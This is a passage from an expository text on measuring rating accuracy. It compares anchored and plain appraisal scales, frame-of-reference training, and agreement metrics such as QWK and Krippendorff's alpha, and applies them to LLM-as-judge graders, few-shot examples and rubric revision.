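Good separation doesn't show that ratings are accurate. A supervisor and subordinates may share a stereotype, such as the belief that friendly managers are bad at planning, and in the model their agreement would count as evidence for the dimensions.

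### Correlation and kappa for AI graders

AI researchers have an advantage over employers because they can usually get people to score the same answers as the AI grader. The most common measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This is differential accuracy with ordinary human ratings in place of carefully prepared true scores, so it also ignores constant errors. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about German law, therefore also reports the average distance from human grades and the level of agreement on which answers pass.

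The constant errors can be very large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, which made them nearly interchangeable by that measure. But Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the humans on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, although Sonnet had the slightly higher correlation. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human scores but failed on those of Nova Lite, another severe model. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may themselves be too high or too low, but the 219-point gap between Llama and Sonnet doesn't depend on them.

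Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each model's average offset. Subtracting that offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The same correction would remove all of rater A's error, but it helped the models much less because most of their error was disagreement about individual essays.

Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, takes some account of constant errors. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) calls it the standard measure in automated essay scoring. The formula, as given in *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for data-science agents, is:

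κ = 1 − Σ*wO* / Σ*wE*, where *w* = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

The sums run over every pair of a human score *i* and a grader's score *j* on a scale with *N* points. *O* is the number of answers that received that pair of scores, and *E* is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the difference between scores is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

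For rater A, the squared gap between rating and true score is always 1. Matching A's four ratings with the four true scores at random would give an average squared gap of 6, so A's QWK is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For B, the actual average is 0.5 and the random average is 3.5, which gives a QWK of 0.86. QWK penalizes A for the extra point and B for the narrow range, and gives B the slightly higher score.

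QWK combines different kinds of error in one number, so a score alone doesn't show which kind occurred. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, observed that several well-known machine-learning contests had adopted QWK even though its relationship to correlation and squared error was little understood. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B had a QWK of 0.38 and Sonnet 4.6 had 0.25. Sonnet's lower score is consistent with harsher grading, but overly generous or erratic grading could also have produced it.

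QWK can also be low despite close agreement when nearly every answer deserves the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave identical scores for one dimension 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet their QWK was −0.11, which is worse than chance. If both annotators give almost everything a 5, chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement, and a few 4s on different items can push QWK below zero. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the percentage of matching scores alongside kappa, which is sensible for any rubric that most answers pass easily.

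### Repeated runs

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement and works with any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it can be interpreted like kappa. Researchers can use it to compare different raters, but in AI grading they often apply it to repeated runs of one grader, as Yamauchi and colleagues do. It then measures only self-consistency, like the comparison of two GPT-4o runs in the surgical study. A grader that gave every answer one point too many on every run would still have an alpha of 1.

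Low self-consistency is still a useful warning, because a grader that contradicts itself can't be right both times. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several models three times each on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, and found alphas from 0.27 to 0.56, well below the 0.8 that researchers usually accept as good. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61% of cases.

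High self-consistency is much less informative. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%, yet Llama's scores correlated less with human ratings and had a larger average error. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated runs made a model's scores steadier but not more accurate.

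### Leniency and halo in AI graders

Researchers now apply the old error measures to AI graders, under somewhat better conditions. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports that one of its five AI graders, Gemma 4 31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on every dimension, and calls this a leniency bias. All five graders scored the same set of models, so Gemma's higher scores can't be due to better work, whereas a supervisor's high ratings might reflect an unusually good team. But without trusted scores to compare against, Gemma could be right and the other four too harsh.

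Halo is still as hard to measure as it was in 1980. Sunkavalli first compared AI graders on Portuguese essays with trained human raters on English ones, and the AI graders seemed to show more halo. When both scored the same English essays on the same dimensions, the human raters showed more. The human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 in one calculation and between 0.36 and 0.59 in the other, although their ratings hadn't changed. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

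Halo measures are more useful when only the grading procedure changes. Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each dimension in a separate request instead of all at once, and median halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays' real strengths and weaknesses hadn't changed, so the drop must have come from the grading, but it doesn't show that the new scores were more accurate.

### Which humans to agree with

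Comparing an AI grader with human scores assumes that the right people gave those scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this assumption with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Narayanan had one AI grader, Qwen2.5 32B, rate the same summaries, then correlated its ratings with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

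| Dimension | AI grader and experts | AI grader and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would call the grader reasonably good if they had only the experts' ratings, and useless if they had only the crowdworkers' ratings. For comparison, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations between 0.40 and 0.75 for seven other models on SummEval.

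A better grader wouldn't have agreed much more with the crowdworkers. Narayanan tried six versions of Qwen2.5, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI grader did.

Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The reliability of their average rating was about 0.83 on every dimension, which most researchers would consider good. The reliability of the experts' average rating ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The procedure may have raised the experts' figures, because they had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores.

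Narayanan doesn't identify why the panels differed, and the result comes from one dataset and one family of models. It also doesn't prove that the experts were right. But the crowdworkers also agreed closely with one another, which weakens the usual argument for expert true scores, including Borman's, that judges who agree closely must be measuring the right thing.

Narayanan suggests checking whether a panel's ratings distinguish between what the researcher wants to compare. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the dimension. They accounted for about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, so those ratings could not have shown which systems wrote better summaries.

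## What happened when anchored scales were compared with plain ones

Testing whether anchors improve ratings requires two forms that differ only in the anchors, and raters who use both on the same people. Most published comparisons also changed something else, such as the dimensions or the type of question. Those closest to this design found a small advantage for anchors or none.

### Separating the anchors from the dimensions

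Smith and Kendall's procedure produces a scale with behavioral anchors, which ordinary appraisal forms lack. It also has people who know the job develop and test the scale's dimensions, which could improve ratings even without the anchors. Burnaska and Hollmann (1974), in *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, compared three forms to separate these effects: a full anchored scale, one with the same dimensions but no anchors, and one with dimensions chosen in advance instead of derived from the job. Thirty graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them one after another during their first year.

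The students were lenient on all three forms. The derived dimensions seemed to reduce leniency somewhat, and they increased the share of variation in the ratings due to differences between the professors. Since all the students rated the same three professors, a larger share means they agreed more about how the professors differed. Both improvements appeared on the forms with derived dimensions, with or without anchors.

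Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, ran a similar comparison with 23 US Navy officers rating their own subordinates. The officers used an anchored scale, a form with the same dimensions and definitions but no anchors, and a form about personal traits. The researchers measured leniency, halo, agreement between raters, and how well the ratings distinguished one subordinate from another. The anchored scale did somewhat better than both other forms on three of these four measures, but the choice of form accounted for no more than 5% of the variation in any of them.

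A share of 5% sounds negligible, but it is easier to judge as a gap between averages. When two equally large groups of scores have averages *d* standard deviations apart, the difference between the groups accounts for this share of the total variation:

share = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

For a share of 0.05, *d* is about 0.46. Suppose the bank's supervisors vary in leniency, so that their average scores on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Switching forms would then move the typical supervisor's average by a little under 0.3 points (0.46 × 0.6). The bank might care about that if it uses the scores to set raises, but its most lenient and most severe supervisors would still differ by much more. The typical effect in the Navy study was also smaller, since 5% was the upper limit.

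*A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, by Borman and Vallon, reports a hospital trial in which anchors did worse than the results on agreement and confidence suggest. With the simpler numbered scale, supervisors were significantly less lenient and distinguished better between nurses. Borman and Vallon suggest this may have happened because the supervisors had not helped to build the anchored scale, and because some of its anchors may not have suited their hospitals. The trial is therefore a fair test of a borrowed anchored scale, but it provides only weak evidence about scales that hospitals build for themselves.

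### Comparing accuracy in the laboratory

These three studies had no correct ratings to use as a standard. To provide one, Borman (1979) returned to videotape in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*. Actors performed two jobs in tapes of five to nine minutes, from scripts that portrayed realistic levels of effectiveness on each dimension. Borman randomly assigned 123 college students to one of five rating formats, with or without training.

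All five formats had already shown promise for reducing rating errors, so the study did not test anchors against a bare scale. The choice of format affected both halo and accuracy. But its effect on accuracy differed between the two jobs, and Borman concluded that no format is consistently best. An employer rating a third job could not tell from these results which format to choose. Only about 25 students used each format, so even the ranking of formats within one job is uncertain.

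One of the few results that favor anchored scales on accuracy comes from a 1982 study by Fay and Latham, described in *Questionnaire Construction Manual Annex* (Babbitt and Nystrom, 1989), a literature survey for the US Army. Fay and Latham had 90 students rate people on different forms. In the part on first impressions, anchored scales and behavioral observation scales both gave significantly more accurate ratings than scales about personal traits. However, raters judge different things on a trait scale than on an anchored scale, so the anchors may not explain the better accuracy.

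### More comparisons in the field

Ivancevich (1980), in *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, pointed out that many comparisons studied students and teachers, and that few sound ones had managers rating subordinates. Ivancevich therefore studied sales staff.

A few other comparisons also took place outside the classroom. In 1973 Campbell and colleagues studied 537 department store managers, whose superiors rated them on anchored scales and also rated separately how often they did each behavior on a list. Another team compared anchored scales with global ratings for two groups of technicians, 74 in the United States and 145 in Australia and New Zealand. A study of 96 police officers tested how useful different forms were for developing staff.

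The table lists these with the earlier comparisons and a 1977 study by Bernardin, which Babbitt and Nystrom also describe. Bernardin compared anchored scales with summated scales, on which the rater answers many separate items and the researcher adds up the answers.

| Study | Form compared with the anchored scale | Advantage of the anchored scale | Advantage of the other form |
|---|---|---|---|
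| Campbell and colleagues, store managers | Frequency ratings of behaviors | Less halo and leniency, clearer separation of dimensions | None reported |
| Burnaska and Hollmann, professors | Same dimensions without anchors | None clear | None clear |
| Borman and Vallon, nurses | Simpler numbered scale | Slightly more agreement and confidence | Less leniency, better at telling nurses apart |
| Borman and Dunnette, Navy officers | Same dimensions without anchors | Small, on three of four measures | None reported |
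| Bernardin, university teachers | Two summated scales | None reported | Less leniency, more agreement |
| Ivancevich, sales staff | Scales without anchors, trait scales | Slightly less halo, slightly more agreement | None reported |
| Technicians in two samples | Global ratings | None on five measures | Slightly higher validity, less overlap between scales |
| Police officers | Plain scale | None | As good or better for officers' attitudes and goals |

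Campbell's study favors anchored scales more clearly than any other in the field. Its raters had helped develop the forms, as Smith and Kendall recommended, and the managers felt that the work had taught them more about which behaviors mattered in the job. But the National Research Council considers the comparison weak because both forms used the same definitions of the dimensions.

The technician study's evidence against anchored scales is harder to dismiss because its five measures included two that don't require a guess about how performance is distributed. These were test-retest reliability (whether raters give the same scores on a second occasion) and criterion-related validity (how well the scores match a separate measure of performance). The anchored scales had no advantage on either, and the global ratings had slightly higher validity. The researchers saw little reason to spend so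 much time and money on anchored scales.

The police study examined what happens after the rating. In theory, anchors help a supervisor explain a score and suggest how to improve it, even if they don't make the score more accurate. The researchers expected both the BARS and the behavioral observation scale to do this better than the plain scale. Officers were most satisfied with the appraisal when their supervisors used the observation scale, and experts judged the resulting goals to be the most specific. But the plain scale was generally as good as the observation scale, and as good as or better than the BARS.

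### What the reviews concluded

Later writers cite a 1975 review by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis, along with several others, for the view that a scale's format has little effect on the reliability or validity of ratings.

Landy and Farr's 1980 review carried more weight because it covered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. Both had also developed behavior-based scales themselves, so they had no obvious reason to dismiss the format. They called for the moratorium because they thought all this work had produced little for the effort. According to the National Research Council, they argued that the search for rating errors had reached the point of diminishing returns.

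Landy and Farr did find that the number of points on a scale matters. Using more than five response categories did not improve reliability, and reliability fell with fewer than three or more than nine. The 1-to-5 scales common in AI rubrics fall within this range, although the finding comes from human raters.

Kingstrom and Bass reviewed the comparisons in 1981 and found mixed results. They criticized the studies for using different statistics, which made the findings hard to combine. They also found little support for the idea that raters do better with scales they helped build.

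In 1991 the National Research Council described a consensus among several reviews that format has very little effect, provided that the scale's dimensions and anchors are clearly defined. That leaves open the possibility that a badly defined scale does worse. Babbitt and Nystrom also found no proof that anchored scales were superior and no sign that they were inferior, and they thought the care that went into a scale mattered more than its format. Because of the cost, they suggested that an organization build an anchored scale only if it could also use the material for something else, such as setting goals.

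### The plain forms often had the same dimensions

One explanation for these weak results is that many plain forms already had much of the procedure's benefit. If researchers derive dimensions from critical incidents, print them on two forms and add anchors to only one, they are testing how the scale is presented. They would need a form written without the procedure to test the procedure itself. Kingstrom and Bass raised this objection in 1981, as did Landy and Farr in 1983.

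Burnaska and Hollmann's results fit this explanation well because the gains came with the dimensions. Borman and Dunnette's results fit it less well because their anchored scale did slightly better than a form with the same dimensions and definitions. Together, the studies suggest that good dimensions matter more than anchors, although anchors may add a little.

Other researchers got conflicting results when they changed how raters saw the behavioral statements. They compared anchored scales with mixed standard scales, which shuffle the statements. In a 1977 study by Finley and three colleagues, cited by Babbitt and Nystrom, the anchored scales produced more agreement between different measurements of the same dimension and separated the dimensions more clearly. But in Dickinson and Zellinger's 1980 study, mixed standard scales separated the dimensions just as well.

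Helping to build the scale may also improve ratings, and this doesn't seem to depend on anchors. Friedman and Cornelius found in 1976 that raters who had helped to construct their scale showed more agreement between measurements, whether the scale was plain or anchored. If Borman and Vallon were right that their anchored scale did worse because the supervisors had no part in building it, involving supervisors in designing whatever form they use could solve the problem.

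This limits what an employer can conclude from the comparisons. If a manager at the bank wrote its appraisal form in an afternoon, the bank might gain a lot from deriving the dimensions properly, even without adding anchors. The same limit applies to AI experiments. Removing the level descriptors from a rubric that carefully defines each criterion shows only what the descriptors add to those definitions. They might add much more to a rubric that names a criterion, such as "clarity", without defining it.

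### Raters may have had reasons to be inaccurate

In 1995 Murphy and Cleveland argued that most raters could judge performance well enough, and that poor ratings were more likely to come from raters' goals and motives than from the lack of knowledge or tools that scale designers had assumed. A supervisor who wants to avoid arguments, for example, can give everyone a 6 on any form.

Some evidence suggests that raters can be more accurate under good conditions than they usually are at work. In a 1978 laboratory study that the National Research Council describes, Borman had people rate videotaped managers and recruiting interviewers on anchored scales. Their ratings correlated with expert scores at 0.69 for the managers and 0.64 for the interviewers, which Borman considered higher than usual for workplaces. The study did not include a plain scale, so it does not show how much the anchors contributed.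 A pooled analysis of 224 samples found that agreement between supervisors depended on the purpose of the appraisal.

But supervisors' motives can't be the only thing that kept anchors from working. The students in Borman's 1979 experiment had no reason to flatter the videotaped actors they rated, yet no rating format was consistently the most accurate.

### Researchers mostly counted rating errors

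C. Allen Gorman, one of Hoffman's co-authors, also argues that the case against research on formats rests almost entirely on measures of rating errors. These errors are barely related to accuracy, so many of the results in the table should count for very little.

Setting those results aside makes some studies more favorable to anchors. In the hospital trial, the plain scale did better on leniency and on telling nurses apart, but both of those depend on how the nurses really performed. The remaining measure is agreement between raters, which was slightly higher with the anchored scale. But the same rule also excludes Campbell's findings on leniency and halo, which were among the best results for anchors, and part of the small advantage in the Navy study.

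The studies with better measures found small differences in both directions, so they don't settle the question in favor of anchors. Agreement was slightly higher with anchored scales among nurses' supervisors and in Ivancevich's study, but Bernardin found higher agreement with summated scales. In the 1979 experiment, accuracy depended on the job. For the technicians, global ratings were slightly more valid. Much of the evidence against anchors is weak, as Gorman says, but the evidence for them has the same weakness.

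### Raters used the scales without keeping notes

Bernardin and Smith objected in 1981 that researchers had tested only part of the original method. Most of the comparisons left out the running notes that Smith and Kendall wanted, so supervisors had to rate from memory.

This could explain some of the workplace results but not the laboratory ones, because the students had just watched a tape of less than ten minutes and didn't need notes to remember it.

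It is also unclear whether anchors improve observation when no record is kept. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, an experiment with unrepresentative anchors, students' ratings shifted toward those anchors whether the students read the scale before or after watching a lecture. This suggests that the anchors affected what students recalled more than what they noticed.

A proper test would need four groups of supervisors, two using an anchored scale and two using a plain one, with one group in each pair keeping notes. None of the comparisons above had this design. If notes helped equally with both scales, an employer could get the benefit by having supervisors keep notes, without changing the form.

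The laboratory studies are the closest precedent among these comparisons for AI graders, which don't rate from memory or try to please colleagues. The 1979 experiment suggests that format can affect accuracy under such conditions, but also that a format that works for one task may not work for the next.

### Some raters may suit the format better

Schneier suggested in 1977 that anchored scales demand more cognitive complexity than other formats. Cognitive complexity is roughly the ability to see a person in terms of many separate qualities. Raters with more of it showed less halo on an anchored scale, but also on a simplified version of that scale, so the result may have little to do with the format. Gorman cites a 1993 study by Hartel in which raters who were good at picking out details from their surroundings gave more accurate ratings on holistic forms. If formats suit different people,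 averaging over all raters could hide benefits for some. But an employer would have to test its supervisors to make use of this.

### After the moratorium

According to Gorman, Landy lifted the moratorium in 2009. In a chapter looking back on the review, Landy wrote that other researchers had cited it more than 500 times. Landy also stood by its argument that rating is much more complicated than it looks, which Landy and Farr had illustrated with a model of the rating process.

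By then, studies of newer formats had given psychologists reasons to reconsider. In 2001 Borman and colleagues tested computerized adaptive rating scales. Unlike a BARS, these scales show the rater two behavioral statements that represent different levels of performance, and the rater picks the one that describes the person better. The program uses the answer to estimate the person's level, then chooses another pair close to that estimate.

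A supervisor at the bank might first have to choose between "asks about a caller's circumstances" and "makes a caller repeat an explanation". If the supervisor picks the first statement, the next pair would describe two better levels of rapport. The supervisor never has to decide whether the worker is a 5 or a 6. Gorman reports that these scales produced more reliable, valid and accurate ratings than either BARS or plain scales. The result supports using concrete behavior in rating, but also suggests that there are better ways to use it than printing examples beside the numbers.

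Forced-choice forms hide the scale even more. The rater must choose between statements that sound equally favorable, and someone else calculates the score. In a 2007 analysis of samples from 29 studies, Bartram found higher validity for these forms than for ordinary scales on which raters mark a level for each item. This fits Murphy and Cleveland's explanation, because a supervisor who wants to be generous can't easily tell which answer will raise the score. The higher validity may also have other causes, such as raters thinking harder about differences.

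Supervisors can also compare workers with one another. On a relative scale, a supervisor might place a worker at the 70th percentile of the team for rapport, instead of deciding whether the worker's behavior matches a description. Gorman cites a 1997 study by Wagner and Goffin in which relative ratings were more accurate than absolute ones, and a 1996 study by Goffin and colleagues in which they had higher validity than a behavioral observation scale. But Roch and colleagues found in 2007 that people consider absolute ratings fairer. The bank also can't use a relative scale to determine whether its best worker is good, because even a weak team has a highest-rated worker.

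Hoffman and colleagues had success with another format, which gives a definition and examples of good and bad behavior for each dimension without tying the examples to points on the scale. Gorman and Meriac could therefore tell their 2015 symposium that format can influence the quality of ratings. That is a weaker claim than Smith and Kendall's supporters had made for anchors, because it doesn't imply that BARS is the format that works. In the adaptive-scale study, BARS was among the formats that did worse.

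By 2016, psychologists had moved on to debating whether employers should rate performance at all. Those who wanted to abolish ratings cited the long effort to improve scales as evidence that the problem could not be fixed, although some reviews had found that users accept behavior-based scales more readily. Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues (2016), in *Time To Change the Bathwater*, replied that misconceptions about measurement still affected both sides of the debate. A review of a century of research, *Performance appraisal and performance management* (2017), covers scale formats as one of eight research areas. Its suggestions for future research concentrate on performance management, the wider process of trying to improve how employees work.

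## Giving raters a shared standard through training and examples

In most comparisons of anchored and plain scales, raters received a form and had to work out its standard for themselves. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer first shows raters what each level of performance looks like. Psychologists began recommending it around 1980, after being disappointed by earlier training that warned raters about halo and leniency. The warnings reduced both errors, but according to Pulakos they had virtually no effect on accuracy.

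A typical frame-of-reference session has four steps:

1. The trainer explains what each dimension covers.
2. The trainer gives examples of behavior at several levels of each dimension.
3. The raters score recorded performances for practice.
4. The trainer compares their scores with those of experts and explains the differences.

Suppose the bank's supervisors listen to a recorded call and give it a 6 for rapport because the worker sounds cheerful. The trainer tells them the experts gave it a 4 because the worker ignored the caller's remark about being ill. If they had only read the scale, they might never have learned that their idea of a 6 was too generous.

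### Training for two different forms

Pulakos suspected that raters need different training for different forms. Raters using a BARS judge how good a performance was, while raters using a BOS count behaviors, which depends more on noticing and remembering. To test this, Pulakos randomly assigned 144 students to six groups of 24. Each group used one of the two forms and attended one of three 90-minute sessions.

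BARS training followed the four steps above. Students heard what they might expect of a manager who deserved a 7, a 5 or a 2. In BOS training, students memorized a list of important behaviors, practiced writing it out, and learned to keep a mental count while watching. The trainer avoided hinting at which behaviors were good or bad. The third session was a role-playing exercise with no instruction in rating.

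The students rated Borman's eight tapes of managers. The trained groups practiced on two of them, so the results cover the other six. The table gives distance from the true scores (lower is better) and agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation averaged over five dimensions.

| Form and measure | BARS training | BOS training | Role-playing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARS, distance | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
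| BARS, agreement | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| BOS, distance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| BOS, agreement | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

BARS users gained most from BARS training, which cut their average error by about a third. BOS training halved the error of BOS users, while BARS training did not help them. Agreement followed much the same pattern, but with only 24 raters in each group, only one of the differences in agreement was statistically significant. Errors on the two forms are in different units (scale points and counts), so they don't show which form is better. Pulakos compared the forms on a common measure in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*. BARS ratings tended to be more accurate, but no form, training or combination was consistently best.

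The gains also depended on the dimension. When BARS users rated how well a manager structured the interview, BARS training reduced their average error from 1.57 points to 0.58. The three sessions made no significant difference for rapport.

The reason BOS training helped BARS users at all is less clear. Pulakos suggests that they remembered the managers' behavior better and could match it to the anchors. But unlike the role-playing group, they had also practiced on two tapes and learned the correct scale values, so the feedback alone might explain the gain. Feedback wasn't enough on the BOS. Students with BARS training learned the correct counts for the practice tapes but still did no better than the untrained group, perhaps because they had been watching for good and bad management instead of counting.

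The result probably overstates how well BOS training would work for an employer. Two graduate students had rewritten the BOS items to match what the managers did on the tapes, so the trainees memorized a list of behaviors they were about to see. An employer can't write a list that matches the next year's work so closely.

### Printing the examples on the form

Training every rater becomes expensive when subordinates as well as a supervisor rate each manager. Hoffman and colleagues therefore put some of the training content on the rating form. Their frame-of-reference scales include a definition of each dimension and examples of effective and ineffective behavior. The examples are not tied to scale points, so nobody has to collect effectiveness ratings for them.

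The field study covered managers about to start an executive business degree. Dimensions accounted for 19% of the variation in ratings on the old form and 31% on the new one. Error fell from 50% to 40%, and the average correlation between dimensions fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Raters seemed better able to tell a manager's strengths from their weaknesses.

But the old form covered 131 managers in 2004 and 2005, and the new one covered 190 other managers between 2006 and 2008. A change in the kind of manager who enrolled, or in who rated them, could have produced some of the difference. The developers had also revised the rest of the form. Hoffman and colleagues compared only the 25 items that appeared in both versions, but raters answered them alongside different items in each version.

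The laboratory study is a better test because Hoffman and colleagues assigned its 151 students at random. One group used the new form, another had frame-of-reference training and used a standard form, and a third used the standard form without training. The two forms had the same definitions and behavior checklists and differed only in their examples. Compared with the third group, the printed examples accounted for 18% of the variation in a combination of five accuracy measures, and the training for 19%. Training did significantly better than the printed examples on one measure, the accuracy of a rater's overall average.

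This is fairly strong evidence that examples can help, but the students rated only two managers, one scripted to be effective and the other ineffective, who are easier to tell apart than a team of broadly competent helpline workers. A trainer also read the form aloud to them, while a busy supervisor might skip the examples. Hoffman and colleagues describe the gains as small to moderate and still recommend full training for employers who use a single rater and can afford it.

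Psychologists who want employers to abandon ratings accept that this training makes raters agree a little more, but say it has not markedly improved ratings in organizations. They attribute this to supervisors' motives, which training doesn't change. It is also unclear how long the effects of training last, because Pulakos's students rated the tapes right after their session. Neither problem applies directly to AI graders, which don't share those motives and can be given the standard again with each response they grade.

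### Scored examples in the prompt

A developer can give an AI grader the second step of the training by putting sample responses and the scores they should get in the prompt. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples is zero-shot. The grader doesn't practice or learn from feedback, and the developer has to include the examples in every request.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe an open-source grading tool that offers such examples as a calibration option. The tool balances the examples between different verdicts so that they don't bias the grader toward passing responses. The authors tested it on students' answers to college chemistry questions, which people had marked against 27 yes/no criteria. With five examples, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% across 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct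 ones wrong, for a net gain of 22.

In a second test, on synthetic chatbot conversations, removing three examples from the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, so differences this small may be chance, but a developer still can't assume examples will help.

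Other studies found larger gains on essays. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B score stories by students in grades 6 to 8, with the rubric in every prompt. Adding scored examples raised agreement with human raters, measured by QWK, by 0.06 to 0.07 depending on the grade. In a more elaborate prompt, where each example also came with the evidence and reasoning behind its score, adding examples raised QWK by 0.12 to 0.18, to between 0.81 and 0.89.

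This resembles the difference between showing trainees a correct score and explaining it. But the elaborate prompt also had other additions, such as instructions to consider whether length or copying explained the evidence, so the explanations may not account for all of the extra gain.

### Separating examples from level descriptors

Human trainees usually discuss the scale and the examples together, so it is hard to tell which helps. A developer can give an AI grader one without the other. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) did this in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, using Llama 4 Maverick on two tasks from a public collection of school essays. The table gives average QWK.

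| Prompt | Essays on patience | Essays on laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric, three examples | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Detailed rubric, no examples | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Generic rubric, three examples | 0.561 | 0.543 |

The examples and the detail in the rubric both helped, and removing the examples hurt more than removing the detail. But the third prompt still had a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how the grader would do with examples alone. It also didn't test a prompt with neither examples nor detail, so it doesn't show whether one can make up for the other.

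*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, compared graders given only a rubric, only examples, or both. Those with only a rubric were too strict, those with only examples were too generous, and those with both came closest to the teaching assistants' grades. The rubric was essential on the harder questions. When a student's answer is unlike any of the examples, the grader needs a general statement of what earns credit.

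*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also reports better agreement on essays after adding examples. Agreement rose from 0.439 to 0.554 for word choice on one essay task, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 for content on another. The edited rubrics also contained extra context, so the gains can't be attributed to the examples alone.

These results support using examples alongside level descriptors, at least for essays and coursework. Hoffman and colleagues similarly found in the laboratory that examples improved ratings on a form that already defined its dimensions.

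### Revising the rubric against human scores

Rubric revision is a rough counterpart to the practice and feedback in frame-of-reference training. The AI grader scores responses that people have already scored, and someone rewrites the rubric until the grader's scores match theirs. Unlike frame-of-reference training, this process changes the written standard instead of the rater.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, automated the whole process. A model scored ten essays and gave its reasons. It then compared its scores with the human scores and wrote a new rubric to address the differences. The new rubric replaced the old one only if it raised QWK on 100 other essays. After ten rounds, they tested the best rubric on essays not used in the revision.

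They started from an official scoring guide, a simplified version of it, and a single sentence telling the model to rate the response from 1 to 6 based on its content. The table shows QWK before and after revision.

| Starting rubric | School essays | English learners' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Official guide | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.58 to 0.56 |
| Simplified guide | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.59 to 0.58 |
| Single sentence | 0.17 to 0.48 | 0.57 to 0.64 |

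The revised single sentence did better than the official guide on both sets. Revision raised agreement much more on the school essays, where it had been poor, and slightly lowered it for two of the rubrics on the learners' essays. Of the five models that Harada and colleagues tried, four improved on the school essays and only two on the learners' essays.

The revised rubrics contained more explicit rules, such as giving a particular score whenever a certain feature appeared. Rules like these can reproduce human scores on one essay task without capturing what makes writing good, and the school essays all came from a single task. Before using a revised rubric, a developer should check that its rules describe something people would want to reward.

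Human scores seem necessary to the process. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to clarify a rubric without them. AI graders then agreed more with one another but not with people.

The method used to search for a better rubric also matters. *SPLICE* (2026) reports on revising a rubric with level descriptors for five criteria, using human ratings of chatbot responses. Revising it step by step raised the average correlation with those ratings by 0.097 across six models. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one made the grader worse than with the original rubric. One successful revision added an instruction that low scores on two of the criteria must not reduce the overall score. The human raters evidently hadn't penalized these qualities, but the original rubric didn't include that rule.

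### Which examples to use and which to hold back

Examples should cover the range of the scale. Huynh and colleagues first worked on admissions interviews for healthcare courses, where 85% of human scores were a 4, 5 or 6 out of 7. They chose one response near the bottom of the range, one in the middle and one near the top as examples. For a question about consoling a grieving friend, this raised agreement with human scores (QWK) from 0.215 to 0.363. Using only high or only low examples worked less well. Picking the responses most similar to the one being scored also worked less well, because nearly all of those had high scores.

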